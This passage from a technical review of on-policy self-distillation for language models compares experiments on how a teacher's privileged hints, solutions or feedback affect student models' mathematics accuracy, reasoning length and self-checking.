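- Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode. SPEAR's main experiments used the older Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.2-3B.
- OPSD's teacher normally reads a full solution. SPEAR's hints are far shorter, and a teacher with so little to go on may add mostly noise.
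- On two of SPEAR's datasets the student's whole answer is one letter, which leaves the loss almost nothing to work with. Zhao and colleagues had up to 1,024 tokens per attempt.
- Zhao and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, capped the loss and stopped after 100 steps, because longer training could make performance collapse in their experiments too. SPEAR's federated training ran over repeated rounds.

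The missing cap probably can't cause a collapse on its own, since Kara and Ersoy trained a 1.7B model without it. The lack of an answer check is a more likely contributor, because RLTF-SD, which rewards correct answers, produced usable models in the same SPEAR tests. RLTF-SD gives no reward for an unreadable answer, but OPSD can keep lowering its loss while the student's answers become useless.

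## Does the content of the hint matter? Tests with altered and missing references

In Tan and Hong's experiment, self-distillation kept most of its gain when the teacher saw only the first quarter of the solution. If the student learns from the solution, replacing it with an unrelated one or leaving it out should remove the gain. Several groups tried this in 2026, and much of the gain remained in most of their mathematics experiments.

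Nearly all of them used Qwen3 models, which can be run with thinking on or off. With it on, the model writes a long reasoning trace in which it checks its work and changes direction, while with it off it answers more directly. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scores 72.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking on and about 23% with it off. A model tested with thinking off can therefore improve a great deal by starting to reason at length, without learning any new mathematics.

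### A solution to a different problem

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* introduces OP²SD, a version of OPSD in which the teacher's prompt contains a worked solution to a different problem and states that this solution is not a hint for the current problem. The student's prompt and the loss stay the same. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

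| Model | Before training | Right solution | Another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 31.1% | 41.4% |

(The smallest model probably starts highest because its scores are from thinking mode.)

On average, the unrelated solution did at least as well for all three models, and 10 points better for the largest. Further runs used Qwen3-4B, with thinking off for both teacher and student, to test what the extra text had to contain.

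| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% |
| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 4.3% |
| The right final answer | 15.3% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 28.5% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 29.6% |
| A wordier version of the same solution | 26.0% |

Reusing a single algebra solution for every training problem worked better than giving each problem its correct solution, even when the algebra solution contained an error that changed its answer. The model can't have learned how to solve the training problems from that text. The choice of text still mattered, though, because the trivial and physics examples left the model worse than before training.

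The result of the run with no extra text is puzzling. A teacher with the same prompt and mode as the student starts out identical to it, so the loss is zero and training should change nothing. The fall to 0.8% suggests that something in the training procedure, rather than the missing solution, damaged the model. Each condition was run only once, so small differences between rows mean little.

### What a reference adds to having none

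A teacher without a reference can still differ from the student if the teacher has thinking on and the student has it off. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* tested both kinds of teacher on Qwen3-8B, always with thinking off for the student. It reports these averages on four mathematics tests and, after separate training on science problems, on three science tests and one mathematics test.

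| Teacher | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Thinking off, right solution | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Thinking off, another problem's solution | 67.6% | 53.7% |
| Thinking on, right solution | 59.4% | 60.7% |
| Thinking on, no solution | 60.3% | 60.8% |

With a thinking teacher, the solution did not improve this model's results. It did help smaller models trained on mathematics, improving Qwen3-4B's results on all three competitions and Qwen3-1.7B's on two. On science, however, Qwen3-1.7B did better on all three tests without the solution.

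In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison. For each of 5,319 mathematics problems, they wrote or extracted six references that ended in the same answer but contained different amounts of reasoning. The shortest averaged 13 tokens and the longest 4,916. The teacher had thinking on. The student wrote its training attempts with thinking off but was tested with it on. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B gained on 384 held-out problems after 100 training steps, and on three competitions after 50.

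| What the teacher saw | Held-out problems | Competitions |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.80 | 4.07 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 | 4.14 |
| Right answer | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| Central method and answer | 2.15 | 4.35 |
| Polished solution | 3.10 | 4.91 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 2.38 | 2.29 |

Training without a reference gave 58% of the best gain on the held-out problems. The polished solution added 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this was the best of six comparisons and isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Revealing the complete trace was no better than revealing the answer.

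Gains were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four attempts with thinking off but solved 62% of the time with thinking on. Here too, training seems to have made an existing ability easier to use.

The reference mattered more for SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family. At step 50, the version trained with the complete trace scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained without a reference. By step 100, every version had fallen below the untrained model, though the one trained with the trace had lost least. When the step-50 versions were tested with thinking off, however, the one trained with the trace scored 10.6 points lower than the one trained without a reference.

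### A category label instead of a solution

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the reference vaguer instead of removing it. A large model condensed each solution into a named strategy, a description of the problem that doesn't commit to a method, or just a category. For the problem of counting pairs with 1/a + 1/b = 1/6, these might be "factor after clearing denominators", "count the integer points that satisfy a symmetric condition" and "number theory, equation in integers". The category hints averaged 18 tokens, compared with 657 for the full solutions.

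| What the teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Description | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

Qwen3-1.7B gained 7.7 points with the category label and 8.0 with the full solution. On the two larger models, the label did slightly better than the solution and remained ahead on average in repeated runs. These figures average the best checkpoint for each competition, which overstates all the gains. A label such as "number theory" gives a model almost no information it couldn't infer from the problem, so most of the gain must come from something else. The teacher again had thinking on and the student had it off. All of these conditions also kept some form of reference.

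Showing the teacher only part of a solution gives similarly modest improvements. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, describes ATESD, which adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees as the student progresses. This method gained 0.95 to 2.33 points on the same three model sizes.

### The thinking-switch explanation

*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reference works by controlling how long the student reasons. A teacher that has read a solution predicts little further reasoning, so training the student toward the teacher's predictions shortens its reasoning, and training it away from them lengthens it.

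Their argument starts with the cap that OPSD puts on each candidate token's contribution to the loss. Once a contribution exceeds the cap, slightly raising the student's probability for that token no longer lowers the loss. He and colleagues prove that the student then trains toward a different target. Tokens under the cap keep the teacher's probability, and the capped tokens split the rest in proportion to the student's own probabilities.

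The remainder example from the previous section, where the correct next token is 3, shows this effect. The last column gives the target for Teacher Reversal Alignment (TRA), a method designed to move the student away from the teacher. This target is proportional to p²/q, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Target with a tiny cap | TRA target |
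|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The hint supplies the right remainder, but the capped loss makes that remainder slightly less likely. He et al. used a cap of 10⁻⁷, which nearly every token the teacher prefers will exceed. Zhang et al.'s cap of 0.05 would have the same effect at this token but would not affect small disagreements.

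Training with the uncapped loss brought the student closer to the teacher. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4% as its answers became shorter. With the tiny cap, students moved away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers more than doubled in length.

This may explain why an unrelated solution beat the correct one in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, whose runs with a non-thinking teacher used the same tiny cap. The student may never have learned from the teacher's solution. If so, these experiments are poor evidence about whether a hint's content could help under a loss that passes that content to the student.

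TRA raised AIME 2024 accuracy to 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8% for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models. With unrelated solutions, it still reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. These gains can't come from imitating the solution, because TRA trains against it. But Kaur and colleagues measured 50.2%, 72.7% and 75.8% for the same models with thinking on and without TRA training. So TRA recovered most of an ability that users could get by turning thinking on.

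Response length alone doesn't determine accuracy either. When the teacher saw only an answer that matched the student's own, TRA lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses from 3,900 tokens to the limit of about 32,000, but accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 16.3% at best. With full solutions and a strong reversal, responses also grew to the limit, and accuracy dropped to zero.

This evidence is too limited to support the claim that privileged teachers never teach knowledge. All the students were Qwen3 models with thinking off, trained with one random seed, and most of the experiments moved them away from the teacher. Moving toward a teacher can help a lot if the teacher is better. When Qwen3-1.7B imitated a stronger 4B model that was not given the solution, its average score on seven tests rose from 35.6% to 53.6%. When the teacher was given the solution, the student's average was only 51.2%, which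 supports the narrower claim that solutions can make a teacher less useful.

### Feedback on earlier attempts: LEAF

A hint can also come from the model's own earlier attempts. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEAF, a method in which the model first attempts each training problem 20 times. Most prompts include the previous answer and the feedback on it, but every fifth attempt starts afresh. The teacher then receives the prompts that led to correct answers, while the student sees only the problem.

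After training on programming, mathematics and science, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 64.7% on new problems, up from 59.4%. GRPO, the best alternative, reached 63.1%. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 59.9% to 63.0%. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions of the correct answers that LEAF had found lowered both models' averages to about 58%, so having more correct answers doesn't fully explain the gains. Longer reasoning may explain part of them, since the trained models' responses were 1.6 times as long as before.

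To see what the teacher needed, Chen, Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy on the training problems with three kinds of context.

| Teacher's context | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Had led to a correct answer | 85.7% | 78.4% |
| Had led to a wrong answer | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Had led to a correct answer, but with the feedback swapped | 79.3% | 76.6% |

These figures are for the teacher, and nobody trained a student on the failed or swapped contexts. Part of the gap between successful and failed contexts also comes from how they were selected, because the experimenters sorted them by whether the next answer was right, and failed ones come more often from hard problems.

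The swap changed only the feedback and left the model's earlier answer in place. For mathematics and science, the feedback is only a verdict of right or wrong, so there was little to swap. The largest drop, from 83.0% to 69.3% for Qwen3-8B, was on programming problems, where feedback includes the failed tests. This shows that specific feedback helps the teacher, but not that the student learns from it.

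In LEAF, self-correction also depended on what the prompt contained. Qwen3-8B corrected 54.6% of its wrong answers on a set of basic Python problems when the prompt included the failed tests, but 16.7% when it included only an instruction to review its work. On mathematics, where the feedback was a verdict, the rates were 29.5% and 19.8%. Hiding the model's wrong answer while keeping the verdict raised its correction rate on mathematics from 30.9% to 53.0%, probably because the model was less likely to repeat an answer it couldn't see.

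All of these correction rates come from the first stage, with the model's parameters fixed. The tests after training give the student only the problem, so they measure how well it solves problems, not whether it has become better at correcting itself.

### Losing the habit of checking

The results so far mostly concern students that write their training attempts with thinking turned off. Kaur and colleagues left thinking on and gave the teacher full solutions, and all five of their models got worse on average across three competitions.

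| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The solution was at least partly responsible. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose to 39.2% when it instead imitated the larger Qwen3-8B without a solution, but fell to 35.0% when the larger model had the solution. Both runs cut off training attempts at 4,096 tokens, so the short attempts can't explain the difference.

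The damage appeared when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the trained models did about as well as before training or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they did the same or worse, and their answers were about a fifth shorter. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution discourages the student from reconsidering. In one trace that reached the right answer, the teacher's probability for the word "but" was about 300,000 times lower than the student's. They also counted "forks", positions where no next token has a probability above 25%. Reading the full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. After Qwen3-1.7B had imitated the larger teacher that had the solution, its use of "wait" fell from 3.9 to 2.5 times per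 1,000 tokens. Its use of the word barely changed when the teacher had no solution.

Suppressed checking is therefore a plausible cause of the lower accuracy, but Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that this has not been established. Zhang and colleagues found that their teachers also discouraged words associated with checking in the setup where Qwen3-1.7B improved. Relaxing the loss on those words barely changed how often the student used them. The missing words may result from a broader change in how the model reasons.

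### Acting on information the student lacks

The teacher can skip the checking because it has the solution. When Kaur and colleagues let the teacher write its own answers, the answers were much shorter but still usually right. The student learned to write shorter answers but didn't have the solution that made it safe to skip the checking.

This is one form of leakage, in which a student learns to behave as if it had the teacher's information. Leakage can also be explicit, as in the "reference hallucinations" that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering the Teacher*, where the student justifies a step by citing a reference that isn't in its prompt. A teacher with a solution in its prompt gives some probability to phrases like "as the reference shows", and the student learns to do the same through distillation.

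The remedy changes the teacher's internal activations while it computes the targets, making it less likely to cite the reference and more likely to reconsider. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. This gave higher accuracy than OPSD on AIME and HMMT and returned both behaviors to their levels in the untrained model.

Other methods try to separate the useful part of the teacher's signal from the part that depends on the reference. Robert and Qader describe one, AR-OPD, that compares a teacher shown the first half of a reasoning trace with one shown the whole trace. The student's target for each token is the first teacher's probability plus 60% of the difference between the two. If the first teacher gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the second gives it 0.90, the target is 0.66. AR-OPD reduced the number of detected shortcuts by more than 20%.

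Even a correct reference can pass on details the student has no basis for choosing. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) had a teacher score the same student text twice, each time with a different correct solution to the problem. In their printed example, only one token was among the teacher's five most probable next tokens with both solutions. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over four partial views of each solution made the targets from the two solutions more alike on 80.4% of 500 problems. So the reference's content affects the teacher, even when it makes little difference to the student's final accuracy.

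### Why the results differ

Robert and Qader conclude that a reference helps only if the student could work out the information in it at test time, and they rank the final answer as the riskiest kind of reference. The evidence for that ranking is weak. Their main example of harm comes from a strong model teaching a weaker one, not from self-distillation. Kaur and colleagues found the answer alone less harmful than the full solution, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments the two gave results within 0.2 points of each other on the two larger models. Giving the answer did lower Qwen3-4B's accuracy in the OP²SD experiments, so its effect seems to depend on the training setup.

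The review also states that references harm thinking models and help instruction-tuned ones, which are trained to answer without long deliberation. Kaur and colleagues' own comparison on Countdown, a number puzzle, only partly supports this. Two instruction-tuned models gained 0.6 points each, while one thinking model lost 1.1 and the other gained 1.6.

The text the student writes during training explains the results better than the type of model does. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, references and tests the same and switched the student's training attempts from thinking off to thinking on. Gains became losses for all three references they tried, and the same happened on SmolLM3-3B with the complete trace. Kaur and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy (59.0%) when trained with thinking off but fell to 53.2% with thinking on. Turning thinking on also makes attempts longer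 and changes how much of each attempt the loss covers, so these experiments can't isolate the cause.

The model family also matters. Robert and Qader point out that even random training signals can improve Qwen models, and almost all the evidence that the hint's content is unnecessary comes from Qwen3. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a reference helped most clearly on SmolLM3-3B.

The content also seems to matter more when the model lacks the ability being trained. In the RLTF-SD experiments, for example, the critique's content mattered on a puzzle that Llama-3.1-8B could rarely solve before training. Qwen3 with thinking off is the opposite case, because it can already solve many of the problems with thinking on. None of the reference-swapping experiments limited training to problems the model fails even with thinking on, where a solution's content would help most.
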